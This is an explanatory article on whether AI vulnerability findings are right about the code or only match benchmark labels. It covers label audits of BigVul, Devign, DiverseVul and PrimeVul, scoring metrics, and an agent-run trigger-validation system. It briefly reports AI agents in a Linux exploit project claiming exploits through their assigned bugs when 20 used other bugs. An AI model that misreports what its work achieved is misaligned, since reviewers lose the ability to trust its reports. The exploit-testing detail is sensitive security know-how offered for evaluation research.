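# Whether an AI model's vulnerability finding is right about the code or only matches the benchmark's label

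## What is the difference between matching a label and being right about the code?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to measure how well AI models find vulnerabilities. A benchmark is a collection of code samples, each with a label that records whether it is vulnerable. The model reads a sample, answers whether it is vulnerable, and scores a point if its answer matches the label. The score measures agreement with the labels, which is different from being right about the code. A label may be wrong, and a model can correctly answer "vulnerable" while pointing to a bug that does not exist.

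AI can find real vulnerabilities, but it is uncertain what a given benchmark score measures. By late 2026 AI agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, find real vulnerabilities in widely used software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) document this in *SoK*, a review led by the US standards institute NIST. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which its agents validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, each of which lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

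### From a vulnerability to a stored label

The usual definition of a vulnerability comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which runs an international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", for instance by reading private data, altering it or crashing the service. A flaw with no effect on security is a bug but not a vulnerability.

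Each vulnerability in the catalogue has an identifier and a CVE record. The record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. The rules recommend naming the faulty function only where readers need it to tell this vulnerability from others, so a complete record may not show where in the code the bug is. Under the rules, the organisations that assign identifiers should also lean towards assigning one when they cannot reach a clear decision, so a CVE record is decent evidence of a vulnerability but not proof.

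For the type or cause, the rules recommend a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. For example, CWE-787, "out-of-bounds write", means that the program writes outside the memory it has reserved, which programmers often call a buffer overflow. A CWE is a type of flaw and a CVE is one particular flaw in one product, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains, so two bugs with the same CWE may have nothing else in common.

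To get code to test a model on, most benchmark builders go to the fixing commit, the recorded code change that repaired the vulnerability. They take each function the commit changed and label the version just before the change "vulnerable". *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) credits this shortcut with making large datasets possible, since no expert has to judge each function. The shortcut also suits the way researchers have posed the task. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% reduced the task to a yes-or-no question about a single function.

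The stored label is the benchmark's recorded answer, and the labelled bug is the specific defect that label is supposed to stand for. The label can fail to match a real defect because, as Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *VulValidate*, finding the commit that fixed a vulnerability is a different task from finding the function responsible for it. Suppose a developer repairs an overflow by giving a function an extra parameter for the size of the buffer. Every function that calls it must then change too, and a benchmark that labels every function changed by the fix as vulnerable will mislabel those callers. Errors of this kind are common enough that Zhang and Chen's audit corrected 19% of the 35,849 "vulnerable" labels it covered.

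Even in the right function, the lines a patch changes may not be the dangerous ones. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, marked the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions, using an AI model for the first pass and then checking every function by hand. In 113 of the functions, the patch changed none of these statements. A common repair is to add a check before the dangerous operation without changing the operation itself.

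Some benchmarks store more than a yes-or-no label. An entry in *RealVuln* (2026) also holds the most precise CWE, other CWEs that a tool could reasonably report for the same flaw, the location, and a written explanation of why the code is or is not vulnerable. A scorer can compare a model's reasoning with the entry, but the entry is still a record that somebody made. Nong and colleagues distinguish what each kind of record establishes. A CWE shows that someone assigned a category, a "vulnerable" label shows that someone asserted a flaw, and a patch shows that a developer changed the code to address one. Only an input that triggers the bug when the program runs shows that the faulty behaviour can occur.

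### Precision, recall and F1

When a model is asked whether a piece of code is vulnerable, a "yes" answer is a flag and a "no" is a clearance. Suppose a benchmark labels 10 of its 100 functions "vulnerable", and a model flags 8 functions, 6 of which have that label.

- **Precision** is the share of the flags that match a "vulnerable" label: 6 of 8, or 0.75.
- **Recall** is the share of the "vulnerable" labels that the model flagged: 6 of 10, or 0.60.
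- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to about 0.67. A model cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that match the label, is less useful when vulnerable functions are rare. The model above matches on 94 of 100 functions, but a program that always answered "no" would match on 90. Risse and colleagues note that such a program would reach 95.5% accuracy on BigVul, a popular dataset in which 4.5% of functions are labeled vulnerable. F1 was the most common measure in the papers they surveyed.

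All of these numbers depend on the labels. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) uses the output of Snyk Code, a commercial scanning tool, as its reference set, the list of bugs against which a scorer matches a model's findings. A model gets credit for reporting the same type of vulnerability as the tool, even in a different file. The benchmark's description warns against reading the resulting F1 as true detection accuracy, since a model that agrees less with Snyk Code could do better against an independent list. Most benchmarks take their labels from fixing commits instead, but the same caution applies. *VulContextBench* (2026) describes the general practice as scoring "verdicts against labels they do not audit".

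### Four questions about one flag

A finding is a flag together with the defect that the model reports, including its place and cause. Given a flag, a tester can ask four things:

1. Does the flag match the stored label?
2. Is the labelled bug in the supplied code?
3. Does the model name that bug?
4. If not, does it name another real one?

Label agreement means that the model's finding matches the benchmark's label, and a script can check it without reading any code. Whether the labelled bug is really in the code depends only on the benchmark, so someone could establish it before any model runs. To decide whether the model names that bug, a scorer has to compare the location and cause the model gives with those of the bug. Pinzger and colleagues, for instance, credit a finding only if its line number matches an exploitable statement and a second AI model accepts the explanation.

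Source correctness means that the defect the model reports is in the code it received, whether or not that defect is the labelled bug. Agreement with the label does not guarantee source correctness.

The last question matters even when an attack works. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux project, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, each supposedly using the bug assigned to the agent. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained full control through a different, previously unknown bug. Those 20 attacks and the bugs behind them were real, but they were not evidence that the assigned bugs were exploitable. OpenAI added an independent check that each exploit uses its assigned bug.

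The phrase "in the supplied code" also needs care, because a function's safety can depend on code outside it. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that divides by a number its caller passes in and crashes if that number is zero. Every caller might rule out zero beforehand, but nobody can tell from the function alone whether they do. A tester who wants a definite answer has to supply the callers or state what they guarantee.

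### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark labels this C function "vulnerable" and puts it in the category "buffer overflow". Suppose also that `name` and `len` come from a stranger over the network, and that `name` points to `len` readable bytes.

```c
void greet(const char *name, size_t len)
{
    char buf[64];

    if (len >= sizeof(buf))
        return;
    memcpy(buf, name, len);
    buf[len] = '\0';
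    printf("%s", buf);
}
```

The function reserves 64 bytes and returns early if the name is 64 bytes or longer. The `memcpy` line therefore copies at most 63 bytes, which leaves room for the zero byte that marks the end of the text, so the buffer doesn't overflow. `greet` has the label because a developer fixed a real overflow in another function in the same file and renamed a variable in `greet` in the same commit, and the benchmark builder's script labelled both functions.

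If the last line were `printf(buf);` instead and the label stayed "buffer overflow", the length check would still prevent an overflow, but the function would have a different, serious bug. `printf` treats its first argument as a template, so an attacker who puts codes such as `%s` or `%n` into the name can make it read or write memory that the programmer never meant to expose.

| Last line of the function | Model's answer | Score against the label | Score against the code |
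|---|---|---|---|
| `printf("%s", buf);` | Flag: overflow at `memcpy` | Right | Wrong, since the check prevents it |
| `printf("%s", buf);` | Clearance | Wrong | Right |
| `printf(buf);` | Flag: overflow at `memcpy` | Right | Wrong, although the function is vulnerable |
| `printf(buf);` | Clearance | Wrong | Right that there is no overflow, wrong that the function is safe |
| `printf(buf);` | Flag: unsafe `printf` | Right on a yes-or-no score, wrong if the model must name the labelled bug | Right |

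Flagging the unsafe `printf` is the best possible answer for the second version. A yes-or-no scorer accepts it only because the label also happens to mark the code as vulnerable. A stricter scorer that requires the model to name the labelled bug rejects it and accepts the nonexistent overflow. Requiring an explanation therefore does not help by itself. If nobody has checked that the labelled bug is present, the requirement only makes the score depend more on the wrong label.

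Errors in the labels can also cancel out and leave the score unchanged. Suppose that, for the model with 8 flags, 2 of the 6 matches were imaginary overflows in functions like the first version of `greet`, and the 2 supposed false alarms were real bugs that nobody had labelled. Suppose also that the other labels are correct and the model named the right bug in the remaining 4 matches. The model is then right about the code on 6 of its 8 flags, and the benchmark really has 10 vulnerable functions. Precision is still 0.75 and recall still 0.60, even though the labels were wrong for half of the functions the model flagged. Real errors will seldom cancel this neatly, and the score alone does not show whether they have raised or lowered it.

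### Why the difference matters

Cyber capability evaluations are meant to show what a model could do with code that nobody has labelled. Agreement with a benchmark's labels can overstate or understate that ability. Zhang and Chen warn that inaccurate labels can reward a model for learning quirks of the dataset, and such a model may find few vulnerabilities elsewhere. A model that reads the code correctly loses points wherever the label is wrong. For example, if one in five "vulnerable" labels is wrong, and those functions have no other bug, a model that is always right about the code cannot get a recall above 0.80. A model with higher recall must have wrongly flagged some of the mislabelled functions. This limit matters more as models improve, because label errors will make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

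Unlike benchmark findings, the reports that software maintainers receive come with no label, and somebody has to read each one. In November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, received 45 vulnerability reports from an Anthropic scanning service. Daniel Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the project's verdicts: 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 was completely wrong. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. By Stenberg's count, 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems in the code, but 36 of those were wrong to call the problem a vulnerability. This is partly because the project had recently raised its threshold for the lowest severity level.

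When nobody has audited a benchmark's labels, a precision of 0.75 means only that three in four flagged functions were labeled "vulnerable". It doesn't show what share of the reports describe a real defect, which would help people plan the work of checking them. Few projects have time to read reports, and there can be thousands to check. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

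## How often does a "vulnerable" label misdescribe the code a model is shown?

In manual audits of widely used datasets, reviewers rejected between 20% and 76% of the "vulnerable" labels they checked. Both extremes come from audits of the same dataset, Devign, so part of the spread reflects disagreement about what makes a function vulnerable. Many of the labels that reviewers accepted are true of the whole program, but nobody could confirm them from the single function the model receives.

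### The changed-function rule

Most large datasets take a shortcut and label a function "vulnerable" if a vulnerability-fixing commit changed it. They usually label the repaired version, and any functions the commit did not change, "not vulnerable". *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced a dataset of the same name with 18,945 vulnerable functions, lists five earlier datasets that label changed functions this way, including BigVul and Devign. The rule fails in three situations.

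Sometimes the commit did not fix a vulnerability. Devign's builders searched commit messages for security-related words and had people review the matches, but many commits unrelated to security still got through. BigVul's builders followed links from public vulnerability records to commits. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reports that most of those links lead to the wrong place for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, because the project is not originally hosted on GitHub. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions.

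In other cases the commit did fix a vulnerability, but in a different function, and the labelled function changed only to fit the repair, as when a caller had to pass a new buffer size. Croft and colleagues describe a subtler case from Chromium, where the bug arose because code passed "true" as a read-only setting instead of a protected memory object. The same commit replaced "false" with a null pointer elsewhere, only to avoid confusion, and the labelling rule marks the code changed by that harmless edit as vulnerable too.

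Developers also put unrelated edits into fixing commits, such as new comments or tidier spacing. *DiverseVul* checked a sample of its own dataset and found that 4% of the sampled labels were wrong only because a commit had changed the whitespace in a function.

### Two manual audits

Croft and colleagues drew 70 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of four datasets. Two reviewers with two to five years of security experience read each function, its changed lines, the commit message and any vulnerability report, then independently judged whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported problem. They did not check whether anyone could exploit the problem. They discussed disagreements and accepted the label in unclear cases.

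The reviewers rejected 20% of the labels in Devign, 46% in BigVul and 71% in D2A. With samples of this size, each figure could be off by about 10 percentage points. D2A's builders used a static analyser, a tool that looks for bugs without running the program, instead of the changed-function rule. They ran it before and after each bug fix and labelled a function "vulnerable" if a warning about it disappeared. More than 97% of the warnings in D2A belong to the tool's least reliable class. Nearly half of the entries have an exact copy in the dataset with the opposite label. The reviewers found no wrong labels in the fourth dataset, Juliet, which consists of artificial programs written to contain known flaws.

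Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the fixing commits and any CVE reports. Each had 15 minutes per function to decide whether it was the source of a vulnerability, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They confirmed 151 of the 300 functions: 39 in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul. They could not reach a decision on three Devign functions.

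Both teams reported their reviewers' agreement before discussion as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.63 for Croft and colleagues and 0.64 for Risse and colleagues. These are respectable values, but Risse and colleagues' two experienced reviewers still disagreed on 18% of the functions after reading the same commits.

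Risse and colleagues also recorded why each rejected label was wrong. They read 100 functions per dataset, so the counts are also percentages of the labels they checked.

| Why the label was wrong | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit fixed no vulnerability | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| The change followed from a fix elsewhere | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| The edit had nothing to do with the fix | 19 | 4 | 11 |
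| All wrong labels | 61 | 50 | 35 |

About half of the wrong labels (71 of 146) come from changes that followed from a fix elsewhere. Identifying fixing commits more accurately would have helped Devign most. It would have removed only one of the 35 errors in DiverseVul, whose builders started from security issue trackers, because the other 34 came from commits that did fix a vulnerability.

Croft and colleagues measured how such errors affect a model's score. They trained LineVul, a vulnerability detection model, on each dataset and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these functions were labeled "vulnerable", so precision was necessarily 100% under the original labels. With the corrected labels, precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A.

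That leaves precision of 71%, 50% and 20% in the three samples, slightly below the shares of correct labels, which were 80%, 54% and 29%. Flagging functions at random would have done about as well. On this evidence, LineVul could not tell vulnerable functions from mislabelled ones, even though every function it flagged was labelled vulnerable.

Wrong labels can also lower scores. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection (Experience Paper)* (2023) reports that label errors cut the F1 of mainstream detectors by 20.7% on average in the worst case. Two methods of cleaning the data improved performance by an average of 10.4%.

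### Why the audits disagree about Devign

Croft and colleagues found 80% of the "vulnerable" labels they checked in Devign to be correct, while Risse and colleagues found 47% correct. The difference is too large for sampling error to explain. Risse and colleagues suggest that it arose because the earlier audit included "not vulnerable" labels, which are more often correct. This appears to be a mistake, since Croft and colleagues state that they checked only "vulnerable" labels.

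Their other suggested explanation is the treatment of functions that call a vulnerable function. Risse and colleagues count only the called function as vulnerable, because repairing it makes the caller safe too. Croft and colleagues considered callers a grey area and accepted their labels. This difference can explain only part of the gap, because the audits also differ on how often the labelled commit fixed a vulnerability at all, which doesn't depend on how callers are treated. Risse and colleagues traced 27 of the 100 Devign labels to commits that fixed no vulnerability, whereas the percentages in the earlier audit imply 5 of 70, or about 7%.

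The rest of the gap is probably because the two teams used different criteria. Devign does not supply CVE numbers, so Croft and colleagues could compare a function only with its commit. A function central to an ordinary bug fix could pass their relevance test but fail the later test, which required a security vulnerability.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, were stricter still. Three reviewers read 50 of the functions labelled "vulnerable" in Devign and judged by majority vote that 24% of the labels were correct. They found that many of the commits did not fix a security problem. The criteria came from *DiverseVul*, which rejects a label if the vulnerability is spread across several functions and a reader could not recognise it from the labelled one. *DiverseVul* found that 25% of the BigVul labels it checked were correct, although its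 percentages imply that this figure rests on only 32 functions.

| Share of "vulnerable" labels upheld | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Strictest criteria (*DiverseVul*; Ding and colleagues for Devign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| DiverseVul | Not checked | 65% | 60% |

Reviewers confirm fewer labels under a stricter definition, and they also disagree about identical code. The second audit's 100 BigVul functions included all 70 from the first, and Zhang and Chen calculate that the two teams agreed on 77% of the shared functions. Zhang and Chen's own much larger audit, which relied on running the code, confirmed 40.5% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels and 55.7% of DiverseVul's.

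The stricter definitions are more useful for a benchmark that shows the model one function at a time. If the bug is in a function the model never sees, a flag can match the label even though the code shown contains no bug. The looser definition makes more sense when the model can read the whole project, because it can then follow the code from a caller to the bug.

### When the label is true but the function cannot confirm it

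Even a correct label may depend on code outside the function, as with the TensorFlow function that can divide by zero. It belongs to TensorFlow Lite, the version of the library for phones and other small devices, and splits a block of data into as many equal parts as the caller requests through `num_splits`. The crash has a CVE record, CVE-2021-29599, and DiverseVul labels the function "vulnerable". The label is correct for TensorFlow Lite, but a reader cannot confirm it without seeing the code that calls the function.

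Risse and colleagues found that a reader could not identify the vulnerability from the function alone in any of the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable. The two reviewers agreed on this question for 98% of the functions, far more often than they agreed on the labels themselves. The following totals, summed from their counts for the three datasets, show what was missing.

| Missing information | Functions | Share | Example |
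|---|---|---|---|
| What another function does or returns | 73 | 48% | What a lookup function can return before the code copies it into a buffer |
| What callers pass in | 64 | 42% | Whether `num_splits` can be zero |
| Global variables and macros | 9 | 6% | Whether a build setting selects a buffer of fixed size |
| Type declarations | 3 | 2% | How large a menu item is, which decides whether a multiplication overflows |
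| The system the program runs on | 2 | 1% | Whether a certain file exists |

"Not vulnerable" labels have the same weakness. Risse and colleagues took 30 functions with that label from each dataset and tried to imagine a reasonable program in which each function would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. For example, a function from the web cache Varnish would crash if another part of the program passed it a null pointer, an address that points to nothing.

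The result shows that the label depends on facts about the rest of the program. It does not show that 82 of the functions are unsafe, and the researchers did not check whether any were. Many C functions crash when a caller gives them an invalid pointer, and few programmers would call them all vulnerable.

The finding about the 151 vulnerable functions also needs some care, because a reader who can't prove that a function is vulnerable may still have good reason to suspect it. For example, a division with no check for zero is worth reporting. Other estimates of the problem are much lower. Nong and colleagues cite a large benchmark in which the supplied code isn't enough to reliably determine the label for about one CVE in six. The figure presumably depends on how much code the benchmark supplies and how much certainty it requires.

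Still, a yes-or-no benchmark requires an answer that often can't be determined from the function alone. Two models may both detect the unchecked division, but one may flag the function while the other assumes that the callers prevent a zero divisor. The score then depends on which model guessed better about code that neither has seen. High scores on such functions need some explanation other than careful reading. Risse and colleagues came close to the best published results on BigVul and Devign with a simple classifier that received only word counts.

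### PrimeVul's stricter labels

One response is to keep only the labels that are likely to be right. Ding and colleagues merged BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar datasets, leaving out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. To build their own dataset, PrimeVul, they then kept a function as "vulnerable" only if it met at least one of two rules:

- **OneFunc:** it is the only function that a security-related commit changed.
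- **NVDCheck:** the description in the US National Vulnerability Database, where experts analyse CVE records, names the function. It is also enough if the description names the file and the commit changed no other function there.

Both rules target the most common labelling error in the audits, which is marking a function "vulnerable" when it changed only because of a fix elsewhere. Ding and colleagues applied their strict criteria to samples of the new labels and upheld 86% of those from OneFunc and 92% of those from NVDCheck. The figure for SVEN, a much smaller dataset that experts labelled by hand, was 94%. Samples of 50 leave a wide margin of error, but Zhang and Chen later confirmed 92.2% of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels by running the code.

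Researchers still use PrimeVul, which has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026), for instance, uses it as the common dataset for comparing detection systems. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative used for the dataset CleanVul, in which a language model scores each code change from 0 to 4 for how likely it is to fix a vulnerability. This filters out edits to tests and other unrelated work.

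PrimeVul's rules make labels more accurate but reduce coverage. OneFunc excludes every repair that touched several functions, and NVDCheck recovers only those where the public description names the right function or file. PrimeVul therefore probably contains too many bugs with simple, local repairs. The rules also don't supply the missing context, since the model still receives one function at a time.

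Models scored far lower on PrimeVul than on BigVul. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul after training on that dataset, but the same trained model had an F1 of 3% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul raised this to only 18%. Better labels are one possible reason for the drop, but Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates, tested on newer code than they trained on, and ended up with a dataset in which vulnerable functions are rarer. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much of the BigVul score came from wrong labels.

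### Supplying the missing context

In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built CORRECT, an evaluation framework that adds the surrounding code to what a model is shown. They illustrate the need for this context with CVE-2017-7875, a bug in a function that assembles a long message from short pieces. The function stored the message's length in a variable that could only hold values up to about 64,000, so it allocated too little memory for longer messages. The fix used a larger type of variable.

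When OpenAI's GPT-4o received only the repaired function, it flagged a different problem, warning that a memory-allocation helper function might fail and return a null pointer. The helper cannot do this, because it stops the whole program when it fails. The warning was still sensible, since nothing in the supplied code showed how the helper handles failure.

GPT-4o then received the vulnerable version and the helper. It flagged the function again, this time saying that an incoming piece might be shorter than 12 bytes. According to Li and colleagues, the rest of the program guarantees at least 12 bytes. The flag matched the label, but the model had missed the real bug and reported one that did not exist.

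CORRECT contains 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. In a manual check of 50 pairs, 98% of the labels were right. For each pair, the framework collects the functions that the target function calls, the functions those call, and the relevant macros, type declarations and global variables. On average, this context adds about 13,200 tokens to 1,600 tokens of function code. The prompt also describes the type of weakness to look for and marks the statements that might be involved.

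Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. Most models were right 50% to 55% of the time without the extra context and with ordinary scoring against the labels. Guessing would give 50%. Under CORRECT, DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model in early 2025, reached 67% and gave the right answer for both versions in 37% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Its precision was close to 0.8, but recall for the best models was only about 0.5.

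The researchers conclude that earlier studies underestimated the models by leaving out context. That is plausible, but the comparison between 55% and 67% does not isolate the effect of context, because the scoring changed too. On vulnerable code, the CORRECT framework accepts a flag only if a second model judges that the explanation identifies the labelled bug. On repaired code, if the model flags some other problem, the framework prompts it to disregard that problem and try again, up to four times. This removes many apparent false alarms, so some of the gain in precision may come from the scoring.

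The added context is also incomplete, because it includes the functions that the target calls but not the functions that call the target. CORRECT shows the model which parameters are unrelated to the bug, but not what values the others may take. In the audit by Risse and colleagues, 42% of the confirmed vulnerabilities depended on that information. The task is also easier than searching a project for an unknown bug, because the framework selects and marks code around a bug whose location is already known.

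### Letting the model say "it depends"

Risse and colleagues consider a benchmark in which a model may abstain when the function does not contain enough information. Such a benchmark would not reward guesses, but it would leave little to score. In their sample, a strictly careful model would have abstained on all 151 vulnerable functions and on at least 82 of the 90 labelled "not vulnerable". Li and colleagues also object to "not sure" answers, because such answers record that context is missing without supplying it.

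It is more informative to ask the model for the condition under which the function would be vulnerable. Risse and colleagues suggest that a model could write a complete example program in which the function causes a vulnerability, which a tester could then compare with the real program. For the TensorFlow Lite function, a correct answer would be that it crashes if `num_splits` is zero. A tester can confirm this from the function alone, then check whether any caller can pass zero.

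## How can testers verify that the labelled bug is in the code?

The most direct way is to run the code. A tester looks for an input that sets off the labelled bug, called a trigger, and checks whether the fault occurs in the labelled function. One working trigger proves that a bug is there, but a failed search doesn't prove that the code is safe, so rejecting a label takes more evidence than confirming one.

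Zhang and Chen used AI agents to test all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul this way. Their system, VulValidate, confirmed 57.2% of the labels, rejected 19.0% and left 23.8% unresolved. Earlier audits mostly covered 50 to 100 functions per dataset, because people can spend hours rebuilding an old program and finding an input that reaches one function.

### How VulValidate tests a label

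The agent was Claude Opus 5.0, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It takes each function through six stages:

1. **Recover the source.** The agent finds the project's repository, checks that the fixing commit belongs to it, and takes the version just before that commit as the vulnerable one. It rebuilds the old program and compares the function in the dataset with the original.
2. **Plan.** Using the patch, the surrounding code and the CVE record, the agent writes down the suspected cause, the conditions that would set it off and the operation in dispute. It also picks an oracle, which is whatever will decide that a run has shown a violation. For memory errors this can be a sanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses as the program runs.
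3. **Build a trigger.** The agent attacks the vulnerable version repeatedly and learns from each failure. If the input never reached the function, it changes the input or the way in. If the function ran but the disputed operation did not, it changes the triggering condition. If both ran but the oracle could not have seen the fault, it changes the oracle.
4. **Run both versions.** The agent runs the vulnerable and fixed versions with the same input, settings and oracle.
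5. **Preserve the evidence.** It saves the source, inputs, logs and failed attempts. Before treating a result as reproducible, it rebuilds the experiment in a clean environment and runs it again.
6. **Decide.** It assigns one of four outcomes under written rules.

The fourth stage compares two results:

y_v = O(d[f_v], x, e)  and  y_f = O(d[f_f], x, e)

Here f_v and f_f are the vulnerable and fixed versions of the function, d is the program or procedure that exercises it, x is the input, e is the environment and O is the oracle. If only y_v shows a violation, the patch changed the faulty behaviour. This doesn't prove that the fault is in the labelled function, because the patch may have changed several functions. The agent must also show that the input reached the labelled function and that the disputed operation ran and caused the violation.

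Where possible, the agent attacks the whole program through a public interface. Otherwise, it compiles the function with the relevant types, checks and calling conditions, and calls it from a small test program known as a harness. A harness makes it easier to isolate the function, but gives weaker evidence that the real program would pass the function an input that triggers the bug.

### The four outcomes

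- **Confirmed:** the complete historical function ran and a real defect occurred, with evidence linking the defect to that function.
- **Label correction:** an attack ran without exposing a defect in the function, the test passed seven checks, and the source code explains why the label is wrong.
- **Attacked but undecided:** an attack ran, but the evidence supports neither of the first two outcomes.
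- **Not successfully measured:** the agent never got a usable run, for instance because the old program would not build.

The corrected datasets leave out every function with an undecided or unmeasured label.

### Why a failed search does not clear a function

An attack can fail even when the bug is present, because the tester tried the wrong inputs, stopped too early or used an oracle that cannot detect the fault. VulValidate therefore requires seven checks before it rejects a label.

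| Check | What the agent must show | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Measured execution | A replay script, the real exit codes and complete logs | Reporting a run that never happened |
| Function execution | A trace showing that the labelled function ran | Using an input that never reached the function |
| Attack input | A saved input, failure condition or timing aimed at the suspected bug | Testing only ordinary inputs |
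| Oracle relevance | An oracle that can detect this kind of defect | Overlooking a fault that did occur |
| Search scope | The entry points and values tried, the limits on the search and the reason for stopping | Treating a brief search as a thorough one |
| Source completeness | A comparison with the full function in the project | Testing a fragment that lacks the faulty lines |
| Patch execution | Counts showing that the disputed line or branch ran | Taking a different path through the function |

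Passing all seven is still not enough. The agent also needs a reason, based on the source code, why the behaviour it tested rules out the labelled bug. Zhang and Chen write the condition for rejecting a label as

N_corr = (C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ C₇) ∧ R

where C₁ to C₇ are the checks, R is the reason, and ∧ means "and".

For example, the first version of the invented function `greet` is labelled "buffer overflow", and its buffer holds 64 bytes. A tester could run it under a sanitizer with names of 63 and 64 bytes. With 63, the function copies the name and stays inside the buffer. With 64, it returns before copying anything. The tester can reject the label because the length check stops every input long enough to cause an overflow.

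A label may still be correct if the code behaves the same before and after the patch, because the patch may have failed to remove the bug. The agent made this kind of mistake when it rejected the label on one DiverseVul function even though an overflow occurred in both versions. Human reviewers later overturned the decision.

### One commit, four labels and one defect

BigVul labels four functions in Zstandard, Facebook's data compression library, "vulnerable" because the commit listed as the fix for CVE-2019-11922 changed all four. The commit added a missing size check to one of them, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, but only debug logging calls to the other three.

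`ZSTD_buildCTable` writes tables into an output buffer. In one mode, it stored a byte without first checking that the buffer had room. If an earlier table had filled the buffer exactly, the byte landed just past the end. This could happen only if the caller supplied a buffer smaller than the recommended size. Without a sanitizer, the program would not crash or return an error.

The agent recorded three rounds of attempts. In the first, the sanitizer reported an invalid write, but the agent's own harness had made the write and no zstd code had run. The agent marked this attempt as superseded. In the second, it tried 40 input shapes and compression levels 1 to 19, looking for a buffer size at which the earlier table would end on the last byte. In the third, it built an input that made zstd choose the faulty mode at that point.

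The vulnerable version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, and the sanitizer traced the write to the disputed line in `ZSTD_buildCTable`. Given the same input, the fixed version returned a buffer-too-small error.

| Function | Role in the fault | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ZSTD_buildCTable` | Made the invalid write | Invalid write before the fix, none after it | Confirmed |
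| `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` | Called the faulty function | 12 calls in each version, with the disputed line running 3 times, and no fault | Label correction |
| Two `ZSTD_encodeSequences` functions | None | 3 calls in each version, with the disputed lines running, and no fault | Label correction |

A model that flagged only `ZSTD_buildCTable` would classify all four functions correctly for this bug, but its recall against BigVul's labels would be 0.25. A model that also flagged the other three would be wrong about them and still get a perfect score.

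The public description of the bug is also misleading. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2019-11922* (2019), describes it as a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of operations. GCVE's *CVE-2019-11922* (2019), a record in another public database, shows that NVD put the bug in the race-condition category, CWE-362, while Facebook chose CWE-787, "out-of-bounds write". The test supports Facebook's category. A scorer that required NVD's category would reject a correct explanation of the bug.

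### When the dataset has lost the faulty lines

A label can be correct for the original function but wrong for the code in the dataset. One BigVul entry contains a 23-line extract of a function that is 129 lines long in the project. The invalid memory access is in the missing part, and the extract compiles and runs without a fault. A model that reports no bug in the extract is right about the code it received, but its answer is scored as wrong.

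VulValidate compares the stored function with the project's repository. If the stored function is incomplete, the agent tests the full historical version and records the difference. "Confirmed" therefore describes the function in the project. Zhang and Chen apply this result to the stored function only if it preserves the relevant code, and otherwise exclude the entry from the corrected dataset.

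### Results for 35,849 labels

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label correction | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not successfully measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Number of labels | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

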